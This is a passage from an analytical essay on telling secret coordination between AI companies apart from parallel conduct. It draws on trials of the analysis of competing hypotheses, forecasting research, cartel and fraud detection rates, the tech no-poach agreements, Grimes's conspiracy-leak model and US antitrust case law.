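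Heuer's layout for the matrix might not help either. When 161 people at a British university saw the same evidence in different formats, those who saw it with the explanations in rows were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence than those who read ordinary paragraphs. Heuer's layout, which puts the explanations in columns, had no such advantage. Anyone who wants to use a matrix could try putting the explanations in rows, though nobody seems to have repeated this result yet.

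### Does ACH make judgments more accurate?

Testing accuracy requires a problem with a known answer. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to learn and use ACH or to work however they liked. The analysts, who averaged about 14 months of experience, had to work out which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of an invented region's population. The analysts knew 12 things about the man, such as his age group and languages, and how common each was in every tribe.

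Combining all this with Bayes' rule, and treating the 12 facts as independent, gives probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. The correct choice was therefore the third tribe. The table combines results from the analysts' written work with the probabilities that they gave afterwards, which the same team analyzed separately in 2018:

| Result | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 36% | 33% |
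| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes (the base rates) | 12% | 52% |
| Correlation between how useful analysts thought each fact was and how useful it really was | 0.68 | 0.17 |

On average, the analysts who used ACH in this trial were slightly less accurate, and their probabilities exceeded 100% by more. People often cite the trial as evidence that ACH makes analysts less accurate and less coherent, but both differences could be due to chance. The margin of error for the difference in accuracy runs from about 2 points better with ACH to 11 points worse. A large benefit looks unlikely, but whether ACH does harm is still uncertain.

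The analysts differed most clearly in how they worked. Those who used ACH were much better at recognizing which facts were informative, which is what the matrix is supposed to teach, but this did not improve their answers. They were also much less likely to use the base rates. ACH has no step for base rates, so an analyst can follow all of its instructions without asking how common each explanation is.

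Only five of the 25 analysts in the ACH group followed their training and counted just the evidence against each tribe. Most also counted the evidence in favor. The trial therefore tested ACH as analysts use it after half a day of training. Following the method more faithfully might change the results, but it probably wouldn't improve them much, because ignoring the evidence in favor is a poor rule.

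Suppose that four items of evidence are each three times as probable under a secret agreement as under a common cause, while a fifth is only a ninth as probable. Together they favor the agreement by nine to one (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 ÷ 9). But if an analyst rates the first four as neutral for the common cause, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) favors the common cause, because the only serious contradiction, the fifth item, counts against the agreement.

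One objection to the trial is that real intelligence never comes as a table of exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel therefore gave vaguer evidence to 227 Canadians with university degrees. In each of six cases, the participants judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. They received a background check that called one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and reports from two informants with different reliability ratings. The cases came in pairs with the same structure but reversed labels, so a consistent person would have reversed the probabilities too.

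On average, people using ACH were off by 22 percentage points between the two cases in a pair, compared with 18 points for the others, a difference of borderline statistical significance. ACH did not bring people's answers closer to what Bayes' rule implied from their own interpretation of the evidence. Both groups were far too cautious. Once scaled to add up to 100%, their answers were on average 13 points away from 50%, when their own readings of the evidence justified 33 points. The ACH group also gave claims they had rated no better than a coin toss about a third as much weight as claims they had rated certain.

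These participants were not analysts and learned ACH from one slide and the exercise instructions, so the trial is weak evidence about experts with long practice. It measured whether their judgments were consistent, because the cases had no correct answers. Still, it counts against the objection that ACH would help once the evidence became vague.

In another experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, people who used ACH tended to count two perfectly correlated facts as separate evidence, and did so even more when the experimenters made the overlap more obvious. Analysts can easily make the same mistake with news about AI companies. If three articles about a secret meeting all rely on one anonymous source, they should share a row in the matrix, but ACH doesn't include an instruction to combine them.

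Analysts could keep the matrix but fill each cell with the probability of seeing the evidence if the explanation is true, an option Heuer mentions. If the items of evidence are independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column together, and then by the explanation's base rate, would be an ordinary use of Bayes' rule. A British Ministry of Defence handbook uses part of this method, according to Dhami and colleagues. It tells analysts to score how likely each item would be under each explanation, but then to add the scores. Adding lets several weak items outweigh one that nearly rules out an explanation.

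### The audit trail

Defenders of ACH reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends the method for controversial questions because it leaves an "audit trail" that shows what analysts considered and how they reached their judgment. That could be valuable even if the judgment is no better. Someone who disagrees about the military-use policies can point to the mark they think is wrong in the row about the Reuters report, which is harder to do with an essay.

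The trial with the four tribes comes closest to testing this claim. Dhami and colleagues checked whether each analyst's conclusion matched the analyst's own written work. It did for 16 of the 25 analysts who used ACH, and for all 16 analysts who didn't use ACH and whose work allowed the comparison. This looks bad for ACH, because a matrix that points to a different answer from the analyst's is a poor record of the analyst's reasons. Heuer told analysts who disagree with their matrix to add whatever is missing from it, and the nine whose answers didn't match evidently had not.

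However, everyone in the ACH group left work that could be compared with their conclusion, while nine of the 25 analysts in the other group did not. An auditor could have found the nine mismatches in the ACH group, but could not have checked the nine analysts who left no such work. So the matrix does seem to make analysts' reasoning easier to inspect, although it may not show their real reasoning.

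Nobody seems to have tested whether the audit trail helps a reviewer. A trial could give reviewers reports with deliberate errors, half with a matrix and half with an ordinary written argument, and count how many errors they find in each kind. In a less demanding study, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND Corporation report, Artner, Girven and Bruce read finished intelligence reports, including 29 assessments that the CIA posted during two weeks in July 2014. Only six of the 29 clearly used a structured technique, and none of those was built around ACH.

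The reports that used structured techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes. But the reviewers knew which reports had used them, and did not check whether the conclusions turned out to be right. In one of their samples, most of the reports that laid out alternative scenarios did not explain where the scenarios came from, so using a structured technique does not guarantee that readers can follow the reasoning.

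### Simpler techniques

ACH takes time, and many of the analysts and managers whom Artner and colleagues interviewed thought structured techniques were too slow for urgent work, but some simpler techniques take only minutes.

In a key assumptions check, analysts list the assumptions behind their conclusion and ask what would follow if each were false. Artner and colleagues describe a CIA assessment that did this with four assumptions behind a widely held view. It covered the evidence for and against each assumption, the gaps in the information, and whether the assumption might once have been true but no longer was. In the military-use case, analysts doing this check would have questioned whether Anthropic changed its policy in November. There seems to be no trial of whether key assumptions checks improve accuracy, but looking up a date takes little time.

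Indicators are observable events that analysts list in advance and check periodically. Someone who suspects that Alder and Birch have a continuing deal could write down today what they would expect to see if it exists. For example, neither company would restore the six-week testing period alone, and their next changes would also match. Listing indicators in advance doesn't make poorly chosen ones informative, so the list should include events that would count against the deal. It also needs a deadline. In the trial with the four tribes, the analysts who used ACH proposed 68 indicators, of which 22 could only have confirmed their conclusion, 19 could only have counted against it, and 27 could have done either.

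Devil's advocacy means assigning someone to argue against the prevailing view. Artner and colleagues report that, according to academic studies, it does not necessarily make a group reconsider its assumptions and sometimes makes people more confident in the view they already preferred. A group may feel that it has dealt with the objections because it has listened to someone who was only playing a part. A colleague who really thinks that Alder and Birch made a deal is probably a better critic than one assigned to argue that they did.

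### Correcting and averaging probabilities

The largest improvement in the trial with the four tribes came from correcting the analysts' answers afterwards. Their probabilities added up to far more than 100%, so the researchers adjusted each analyst's numbers to total 100%. For example, someone who answers 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% gives a total of 120%. Subtracting five points from each answer brings the total to 100% while changing the numbers as little as possible. This method reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Dividing each answer by the total instead reduced it to 13.

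The same correction works for the explanations of what Alder and Birch did. Suppose an observer gives 20% to chance, 40% to a common cause, 50% to reaction, 15% to tacit coordination, 0% to open coordination and 25% to a secret agreement. These add up to 150%, so the observer should divide each by 1.5, which lowers the probability of a secret agreement to about 17%.

People's probabilities are especially likely to add up to more than 100% when they divide a question into many parts. When the same analysts judged only whether the captured man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two probabilities added up to almost exactly 100%. An observer who separately considers a deal over dinner, a deal through a shared investor and a deal at the request of an intelligence agency may give each 10%, for a total of 30%, even if they would have given only 15% to a secret agreement of any kind.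 Estimating the total first makes it easier to see that the separate estimates are too high.

After correction, averaging the answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error further, to 9 points, which is 61% below the typical analyst's original error. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three people, so a small team can get nearly all of it.

These gains look less impressive next to some very simple answers. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by about as much, because the averages end up near 25% for each tribe, which is not very far from the correct probabilities. Someone who answered 25% four times would have been off by 13.5 points, much less than the typical analyst. Someone who ignored all 12 facts about the man and repeated the sizes of the tribes would have been off by 9.5 points, almost as good as the corrected average of 50 professionals, but would have chosen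 the wrong tribe as the most probable. Averaging real analysts' answers also improved the ranking of the tribes, which averaging random numbers did not.

Averaging can't remove errors that everyone shares, as when three observers have all read the same misleading article about Alder and Birch. It therefore helps to have people write down their probabilities before they discuss the case, and to include someone who gets information from elsewhere.

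Another correction uses a person's track record. Intelligence analysts' forecasts on the job have tended to be underconfident, so events they call 70% likely happen more than 70% of the time. Moving such forecasts further from 50% makes them more accurate. But the same adjustment would make an overconfident person's forecasts less accurate, so it works only for people who have recorded enough forecasts to know which way they err.

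Training in probability can also help. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier study in which intelligence analysts gave probabilities for two answers to each of eight problems and then chose one. Before training, only 53% met the low standard of always choosing the answer they had rated more probable. After brief training in drawing the numbers as a branching diagram, 83% did.

### Forecasting tournaments

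The best evidence that training can improve forecasts of real events comes from the Good Judgment Project, which competed from 2011 to 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. The organizers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

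In 2014, Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported that training in probability, working in teams, and grouping the most accurate forecasters into elite teams had each improved accuracy during the project's first two years. The project had assigned volunteers at random to training and to teams, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain the first two results. The elite teams' results are harder to interpret because their members had already proved to be good forecasters.

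In a 2016 paper, Welton Chang and colleagues examined the training over all four years of the tournament. Forecasters who received it had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than those who did not. The improvement is modest, but the training took less than an hour, and no trial of ACH has shown a similar gain.

The training taught forecasters to start from a reference class, then adjust for what is different this time, and to average estimates when they had several. Suppose the question is whether Alder and Birch will go back to six weeks of testing within a year. If AI companies had loosened 30 safety commitments in recent years and restored three of them within a year, a forecaster would start at 10%. News that a regulator was considering a minimum testing period might then raise the estimate to 20%. A forecaster who started with the news could easily say 50%.

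The trials tested the training as a package, so they can't show how much of the gain came from this one piece of advice. Chang and colleagues also found that forecasters who mentioned comparison classes in their explanations tended to be more accurate, but that may be because careful forecasters are more likely to mention them. The result fits the trial with the four tribes, where most of the analysts would have done better by repeating the base rates.

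Tournament questions have clear answers that become public within months, but whether two companies have a secret agreement may stay unknown for decades. Forecasters therefore get hardly any feedback on such questions, and nobody can calculate Brier scores for their answers. They can instead forecast the visible consequences of each explanation, such as whether the next policy changes will match or whether a regulator will open an investigation. Someone who believes in a secret deal and keeps forecasting these consequences badly has reason to doubt that belief.

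Markets are another way to combine forecasts. The US intelligence community has run a classified prediction market, in which analysts trade on future events. In 2018, Stastny and Lehner reported that its forecasts were substantially more accurate than those analysts had produced in the usual way. Mandel replied a year later that it was too soon to tell whether the market was more accurate.

Skill at forecasting elections and wars may not carry over to AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments on such events, whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They put the chance at about 2% on average, and AI experts put it at about 9%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One question can't settle how good a group of forecasters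 is, but both groups had few similar past cases to draw on.

That question was also about what AI can do, and there seems to be no large scored record of forecasts about what AI companies will decide or which rules governments will pass. The loosening of limits on military use would have been a good test. In 2023, a forecaster could have asked how many of the leading companies would relax their limits by March 2025, and when each would do so. A cluster of similar moves is less surprising to someone who predicted it from public pressures, so a forecast written before the first move would have shown how surprising the cluster was.

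## How common hidden coordination is and how long it stays hidden

Nobody can count secret agreements directly, so any estimate of how common they are has to come from records of cartels, frauds and other secrets that came out. These records also bear on how quickly secret agreements come to light, a separate question that is easily confused with the first.

### Price-fixing cartels

Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated that US authorities had at most a 13% to 17% chance of catching a given price-fixing conspiracy in a given year. Bryant and Eckard couldn't count undetected cartels, so they looked at how long the detected ones had lasted. The faster authorities catch cartels, the shorter those durations tend to be.

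If authorities detect 15% of the remaining cartels each year, the share still undetected after t years is 0.85^t, which is 44% after five years and 20% after ten. This assumes the cartels keep operating. Authorities may never find one that breaks up quietly. If 15% of the cartels left after each year's detections also dissolved and were never found, authorities would catch only 54% of all cartels.

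Ormosi (2014), in *A Tip of the Iceberg?*, borrowed a method that ecologists use to count wild animals. Suppose someone marks 100 fish in a pond, puts them back, and later catches 50 fish, ten of them marked. The second catch included a tenth of the marked fish, so it probably included about a tenth of all the fish, and the pond would hold about 500. For cartels, the marked fish are firms that the European Commission has caught once. If it catches a firm in 1990 and again in 1995, the years in between count as misses.

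In a 2011 version of the study, Ormosi applied this method to 492 firms that the Commission caught between 1984 and 2005, 94 of them more than once. The estimated chance of detection was below 20% in all but three years and often below 10%. Ormosi considers these estimates an upper limit, because firms that have never been caught are probably better at hiding. But the estimates may also be too low, because a firm that behaved honestly between two cartels still counts as having escaped detection in those years. The two methods have different weaknesses and produce similar results, so 10% to 20% a year is a reasonable estimate for the kind of cartel that authorities eventually catch.

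An observer can use the same rate to judge how much continued secrecy should lower their estimate that an agreement exists. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that Alder and Birch have a secret agreement. If nothing comes out, that estimate should fall to about 7% after two years and just under 5% after five. It should fall more slowly if no authority is looking for an agreement.

### Corporate fraud

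*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many frauds stay hidden. Andersen had audited the energy company Enron, whose fraud came to light in late 2001. About a fifth of large US public companies had also used Andersen, and they suddenly faced new auditors, suspicious journalists and investors who hoped to profit from the next scandal.

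Dyck and colleagues compared how often fraud surfaced at former Andersen clients and at other companies. They counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, because the extra scrutiny of former Andersen clients came too late to deter those. Suppose three frauds surfaced per 100 former Andersen clients and one per 100 other companies. If both groups cheated equally often, normal scrutiny found at most a third of the frauds, and perhaps less, because the extra scrutiny probably missed some too.

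Dyck and colleagues estimated that about a third of frauds surface, with a margin of error from 24% to 45%. From this, they calculated that about 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The cases were allegations that the companies settled, so nobody proved intent. The estimate of a third also comes from frauds that auditors exposed and from corrected accounts. For securities fraud in general, they estimated that 47% surfaces, which would reduce the 10% to about 7%.

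Most frauds don't involve a competitor, though some conceal a deal with one. For example, Sotheby's shareholders sued the auction house for failing to disclose that it was fixing prices with its rival Christie's. The fraud figures are therefore better evidence of how often large companies mislead investors than of how often they collude with each other.

### The agreements not to recruit

In the 2000s, several large technology companies secretly agreed not to approach one another's employees about jobs. This is probably the closest documented precedent for a secret agreement between AI companies, because it involved famous rivals and a few executives who knew each other well.

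The first of the agreements not to cold-call another company's employees was between the film companies Lucasfilm and Pixar. The US Department of Justice (2010) described five more when it announced a settlement with six of the companies. Apple and Adobe had one by May 2005, and Apple and Google by 2006. Apple and Pixar, Google and Intuit, and Google and Intel followed in 2007. These five covered all employees, whatever their job or location, although the one with Intuit restricted only Google. Apple, Google and Adobe kept do-not-call lists for their recruiters, while Pixar and Intel instructed their human resources staff. An engineer at Apple would have noticed only that certain companies never called, and the companies announced nothing that could have made outsiders suspicious.

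The proof came mainly from emails, many of which Judge Lucy Koh quoted in an order in the employees' lawsuit (Koh, 2014, *In re: High-Tech Employee Antitrust Litigation*). In May 2005, Adobe's chief executive, Bruce Chizen, proposed to Steve Jobs of Apple that a ban on recruiting each other's employees cover only senior staff. Jobs replied that he would tell Apple's recruiters they were free to approach everyone else at Adobe. Chizen immediately gave in, and the next day Adobe told its recruiters not to solicit "ANY Apple employees, and vice versa".

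Jobs was equally forceful with Google. When he heard that Google was recruiting from the team behind Apple's web browser, he told its co-founder Sergey Brin that hiring even one member "means war". Apple's head of human resources later wrote that the two companies had "recently agreed not to recruit from one another". In 2006, Google gave up plans for an engineering center in Paris because Jobs didn't want it to hire former Apple engineers. In 2007, a Google recruiter contacted an Apple employee, and Jobs complained to Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt. Google fired the recruiter within the hour, and Jobs forwarded a colleague Schmidt's apology with a smiley face.

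Schmidt knew that the agreements were risky. When a colleague asked about sharing details of Google's list with competitors, he wrote in an email that he preferred to do it verbally so as not to "create a paper trail over which we can be sued later". Pixar's executives, however, told their staff to keep a paper trail.

Some companies refused to join. Jobs threatened the phone maker Palm with a patent lawsuit if it did not agree, but its chief executive, Edward Colligan, replied that the proposal was "likely illegal". Facebook turned down a truce with Google in 2008. People at both companies therefore knew that such offers were being made, but there is no sign that either company disclosed them publicly at the time.

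The Department of Justice sued in September 2010, more than five years after the deal between Apple and Adobe. The companies' settlement banned such agreements for five years. Employees also sued over lost wages in a class action that, according to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, covered about 64,000 people. The employees' expert estimated the damage at $3.05 billion. Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar settled for a total of $20 million, and in 2014 Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel agreed to pay $324.5 million. Judge Koh rejected the 2014 settlement as too low, calculating that the four companies would owe at least $380 million at the rate the first three had paid. In 2015 she gave preliminary approval to a new $415 million settlement, and the case never went to trial.

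Four of the six agreements were between companies that shared a chief executive, director or adviser. Jobs ran both Apple and Pixar, and Intel's chief executive sat on Google's board. Bill Campbell was chairman of Intuit, a director of Apple and an adviser to Google. These ties are public, so outsiders can look for them among AI companies. But the ties alone are weak evidence of coordination, because many companies that share a director have no secret agreement.

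### How many people can keep a secret

People often dismiss a suspected plot by saying that someone would have talked. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this argument into a formula. If N people know a secret and each has a probability p of exposing it in any year, the probability that it has come out after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

Here (1 − p)^N is the probability that nobody leaks in a given year, so the expression in square brackets is the probability that somebody does. Grimes uses this probability as the average number of leaks per year, but a probability can never exceed one. Under the formula, a secret that everyone on Earth knows therefore has a 37% chance of lasting a year. This flaw hardly matters for small groups.

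Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets. The first was PRISM, the internet surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors observed Black men with syphilis without giving them penicillin. The third was the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic methods.

| Case | People Grimes counted | Years before exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
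|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

To get these rates, Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. The rates follow correctly from that assumption and the formula, but the highest is 60 times the lowest. Using each in turn gives very different probabilities that a secret will come out within ten years:

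| People who know | At 4.1 leaks per million | At 245 leaks per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.0% | 89% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 11% |

At the lower leak rate, which Grimes uses for his main results, 1,000 people have a 96% chance of keeping a secret for ten years. His conclusion that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people "quickly become untenable" sounds stronger than that because he allows conspirators only a 5% risk of exposure. That limit makes sense for people planning a conspiracy, but an outsider who wants to rule one out needs the probability of exposure to be high.

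The model is more useful against theories that need hundreds of thousands of conspirators. Grimes calculates that if all 411,000 people who worked for NASA had known about a faked moon landing, it would have had a 95% chance of being exposed within four years. The model gives almost no reason to expect a leak from a small group. If five people knew about a deal between Alder and Birch, the probability of a leak within ten years would be about 1% even at the higher rate.

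Cartels come out much faster than this. At a 15% yearly chance of detection, about 80% come out within ten years. If 50 people knew about a typical cartel, each would have to leak at more than 14 times the FBI laboratory's rate for leaks alone to produce that result. But customer complaints and office raids can also expose a cartel, and Grimes leaves out discovery by outsiders. Whether anyone is investigating Alder and Birch probably matters more than whether five people or 50 know.

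The original paper also contained a mathematical error. For groups that shrink as members die, Grimes applied the leak rate at the end of the period to the whole period. In his graphs, the probability that a secret had already come out therefore fell over time. Three days after publication, a reader compared this to dead patients coming back to life in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016). In a published correction (2016), Grimes replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over the whole period. The results for groups of constant size, including those in the table, did not change.

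Other criticisms are harder to answer. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes counted whole institutions instead of the people who knew. Most NASA employees would not have needed to know about a faked landing. Grimes also dated the Tuskegee secret from 1947, when penicillin made the study's ethics clearly worse. Hagen argues that it began in 1932 and lasted 40 years, because the doctors deceived the men from the start. Using 40 years would lower the Tuskegee leak rate from 4.2 to 2.6 per million. The philosopher M. R. X. Dentith, whom Hagen cites, notes that the doctors published their work in medical journals, so it was not an ordinary secret.

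Grimes also assumes that a single leak is enough to expose a secret. Hagen points out that in 2006, seven years before Snowden's leaks, Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, described the company's cooperation with the NSA, with little result. Snowden had documents, but a former Birch employee who only remembers a phone call might have as little effect as Klein did. Hagen also argues that because one large secret lasted 40 years, it is impossible to dismiss others of similar size and age. This goes too far, because one case shows that such secrets can last that long, but not how often they do.

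### The secrets that never came out

All three of Grimes's cases eventually became public, as did every cartel in the detection studies. Nobody knows how many secret programs like PRISM there have been. If there were 20 and only one came out within six years, the chance of exposure over that period would be about 5% instead of 50%, and the leak rate would be 14 times lower than Grimes's estimate.

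Exposed agreements may also be unusually well documented. We know about the recruiting deals in such detail because executives put them in writing. If they had all preferred to talk, as Schmidt did, the agreements might have been much harder to prove. Famous cases can therefore make outsiders too confident that real agreements produce incriminating emails.

The Andersen study handles this problem best, because an auditor's collapse exposed a whole group of companies to scrutiny, whether or not anyone suspected them. Nothing similar has happened to AI companies. If a court opened one company's files because of a suspicion, those files would be weaker evidence about the other companies, since the suspicion might be well founded.

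### Which companies to compare

Estimates of how common hidden coordination is can depend more on the reference class than on the detection rate. Ormosi's data contain 685 offences over about 22 years, or 31 a year. If the Commission caught 15% of offenders each year, about 200 firms were in such cartels at any one time. If it caught 5%, there were about 600. Europe has tens of thousands of large companies, so the share was probably no more than about 2%. Smaller cartels handled by national authorities would add to this, but the chance that two particular companies have an agreement with each other must be lower.

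For large technology companies, the recruiting case gives a higher figure, but it depends on which companies are counted. Among the seven companies named in the lawsuit, six of the 21 possible pairs (29%) had an agreement. But these companies were named because they had agreements. Adding Palm and Facebook, which refused such agreements, lowers the share to 17%. If there were 20 comparable companies, and so 190 pairs, the share was 3%. If two-thirds of such agreements stayed hidden, as Dyck and colleagues estimate for fraud, that 3% would rise to about 9%.

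Firms that authorities have already caught are a third possible class. In Ormosi's data, 19% of them were caught more than once. FREE Policy Briefs reports that 89 of the 510 cartel members the Commission fined between 1998 and 2014 (17.5%) were multiple offenders. Some may have been in several cartels at once rather than returning to collusion after a fine.

When firms are already under suspicion, the right prior depends on where the suspicion came from. If someone suspects Alder and Birch only because they moved on the same day, using that suspicion to justify a high prior and then updating on the same-day move would count the evidence twice. A leaked memo from an earlier year would be a legitimate reason to start with a higher prior.

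We also have to specify what the agreement was about. Apple and Google's deal on recruiting would not have explained a shared release date. The 3% to 9% for technology companies covers a recruiting agreement at any time over about five years, so the prior for an agreement behind one particular move should usually be lower. AI companies may have more reason to agree on some subjects than on others, and their small number makes private contact easier. Taking all this into account, these ranges seem defensible, though they are partly a matter of judgment:

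| What an observer knows, apart from the matching moves | Prior probability that a secret agreement explains them |
|---|---|
| Two large companies are in the same industry | Under 1% |
| They also have regular private contact, and both would gain from an agreement on this subject | 1% to 10% |
| One of them has also made a secret agreement with a competitor before | 5% to 20% |

Older conduct deserves less weight. Google's history would put it in the last row, but the recruiting agreements became public more than 15 years ago, and Google has a different chief executive now. Executives may have learned from the lawsuits to avoid such deals, or only to avoid writing about them.

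The middle row suits Alder and Birch best. If new evidence were 20 times as probable under a secret agreement as under the other explanations, it would raise a prior of 1% to 17% and a prior of 10% to 69%. An observer should report both figures, because reporting only one would hide how much the conclusion depends on the prior.

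## How courts tell an agreement from parallel conduct

An observer who starts with a 1% to 10% probability of a secret agreement needs strong evidence to change that estimate much. American judges have been weighing evidence of such agreements since the 1930s. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids any "conspiracy, in restraint of trade", so it applies only when two or more parties act together. A gas station owner can legally match the price across the street, but the two owners could go to prison if they agreed on the price by phone, even though drivers would see the same prices in both cases.

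Lawyers call matching prices parallel conduct, whatever the reason for them. In 1962 the law professor Donald Turner argued that judges could not sensibly ban parallel conduct itself, because they would have to order companies to set prices as if they had no rivals. Judges therefore had to decide what further evidence shows an agreement. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court asked for evidence of "a conscious commitment to a common scheme", which companies can make without writing anything down.

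### Films, televisions and telephones

In July 1934, a manager at Interstate Circuit, which ran the leading movie theaters in several Texas cities, wrote to eight film distributors. He demanded that they stop supplying their better films to theaters that would later show them for less than 25 cents an evening ticket or in double features. Each letter listed all eight distributors as recipients, so each knew its competitors had received the same demand. The distributors then imposed the restrictions in the largest cities.

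In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court upheld a finding that eight distributors had conspired, although the government had no direct evidence that they had talked to one another. The new terms were a sharp break with past practice. A distributor that imposed them alone risked losing business to the other seven, while all eight could expect to gain if they acted together. The distributors also failed to call as witnesses the senior executives who could have denied a deal, and the justices treated this as strong evidence against them. The Court held that it was enough that the distributors knew they had been invited to act together and then took part.

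*Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) involved similar conduct, but the distributors won. The owner of the Crest, a new theater in a suburban shopping center in Baltimore, asked the major distributors for first-run films. They all refused and kept supplying those films only to downtown theaters. But the Crest drew on a much smaller population than the downtown theaters, so each distributor had its own reason to refuse, regardless of what the others did. This time the executives testified and denied any collaboration. The jury believed them, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict, writing that parallel conduct alone does not conclusively establish an agreement.

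Several of these distributors had recently lost another conspiracy case in the Supreme Court. That was a reason to think a conspiracy more likely from the start, but it couldn't show that they had also conspired against the Crest.

In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), American television makers accused their Japanese competitors of conspiring for about 20 years to sell televisions in the United States at a loss, drive the American companies out of business, and then raise prices. The plaintiffs had plenty of evidence of cooperation, including agreements on minimum export prices. But a minimum price tends to keep prices up, which helps competitors. The alleged plan would also have required two decades of losses, and the Japanese companies were still not close to a monopoly, since two American companies, RCA and Zenith, had the largest market shares.

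By five votes to four, the justices held that plaintiffs in such a case need evidence that "tends to exclude the possibility" of independent action, and that this evidence must be more persuasive if the alleged plot makes little economic sense. In Bayesian terms, an implausible plot has a low prior, so proving it requires evidence with a high likelihood ratio.

*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) concerned an earlier stage of a lawsuit, before the plaintiffs could see internal documents. Telephone customers accused four regional companies of agreeing to obstruct new competitors and to stay out of one another's territories. Beyond the parallel conduct, the customers could point to little more than a few public remarks, such as one chief executive's comment that competing in a neighbor's territory might earn "a quick dollar" but would not be right. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because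 companies that had developed as monopolies had their own reasons to stay in their own territories. A complaint must contain enough facts to make an agreement plausible, though not necessarily probable.

In a footnote, the justices wrote that parallel conduct would be enough for a complaint only if it probably did not result from "chance, coincidence, independent responses to common stimuli, or mere interdependence". That list covers four of the six explanations for the moves of Alder and Birch: chance coincidence, common cause, reaction and tacit coordination. Their same-day cut in testing would very likely not meet this standard, since each had an obvious reason to want shorter tests.

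### Plus factors

Lawyers use the term "plus factor" for evidence beyond parallel conduct that makes an agreement more probable than independent action. There is no official list, but judges often consider whether the companies:

- acted against their own interests, meaning that the move would have cost each of them money if the others had not joined in
- had a motive to conspire
- had an opportunity to conspire, such as a trade meeting
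- communicated with one another about the subject
- changed their behavior abruptly and without another good reason

Birch saves three weeks by cutting its tests, whatever Alder does, so the cut is not against its interest. If both companies had lengthened their tests to twelve weeks on the same day, an agreement would be easier to believe, because a company that delays its models alone can lose customers. Simultaneous moves toward caution can therefore be better evidence of coordination than simultaneous moves away from it, even though the public is likely to be more suspicious of moves away from caution.

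*Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law* (2011), by William Kovacic, Robert Marshall, Leslie Marx and Halbert White, criticizes courts for usually listing plus factors without asking how strong each one is. It ranks them by how strongly each supports an inference of explicit collusion, and calls the strongest "super plus factors". These include payments or transfers of sales between rivals that make no sense for companies acting alone, and detailed knowledge of a rival's transactions that the rival would normally keep secret. Prices well above what a reliable statistical model of costs and demand predicts can also qualify. Motive and opportunity rank much lower, because most companies in a concentrated industry have both.

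Suppose that 95% of colluding companies and 90% of other companies send people to the same conferences as their rivals. Attending the same conferences then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. If 30% of colluding companies pay a rival that has sold less than its agreed share, and only 0.1% of other companies make such a payment, the ratio is 300. But finding no such payment multiplies the odds of collusion by only 0.7, because most colluding companies in this example don't make one. Combining weak factors also adds little, since five independent factors with ratios of 1.1 each multiply the odds by only about 1.6.

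Critics also object that some plus factors fit tacit coordination as well as they fit an agreement. A company that raises its price expecting rivals to follow acts against its own interest unless they do, even if the companies never communicated. Having few rivals is also enough to give it a motive to coordinate. In the *Flat Glass* case (2004), a federal appeals court acknowledged that evidence of a motive and of acts against self-interest may largely restate that the companies depend on one another's decisions. The more traditional evidence of conspiracy, such as communications, therefore matters most.

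The four largest American mobile carriers were accused in a lawsuit of colluding on the price of text messages, which each had raised although its costs were falling. In 2010 the appeals judge Richard Posner allowed the case to proceed, partly because the carriers had changed their pricing at about the same time. The plaintiffs then obtained internal documents, including an email in which a T-Mobile employee called a price increase "colusive". In 2015 Posner ruled for the carriers. The email did not mention any contact with a competitor, and all of the evidence was compatible with each carrier watching the others and following their prices. Posner thought that such tacit coordination probably harmed customers in much the same way as an agreement, but it was legal.

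### Seven days in September 2026

The plus factors are harder to apply to the AI companies' calls for a slowdown in September 2026, because much of the supposed coordination happened in public. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 10 September that OpenAI wanted compulsory testing, independent assessment and evaluations before release. Two days later, Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown.

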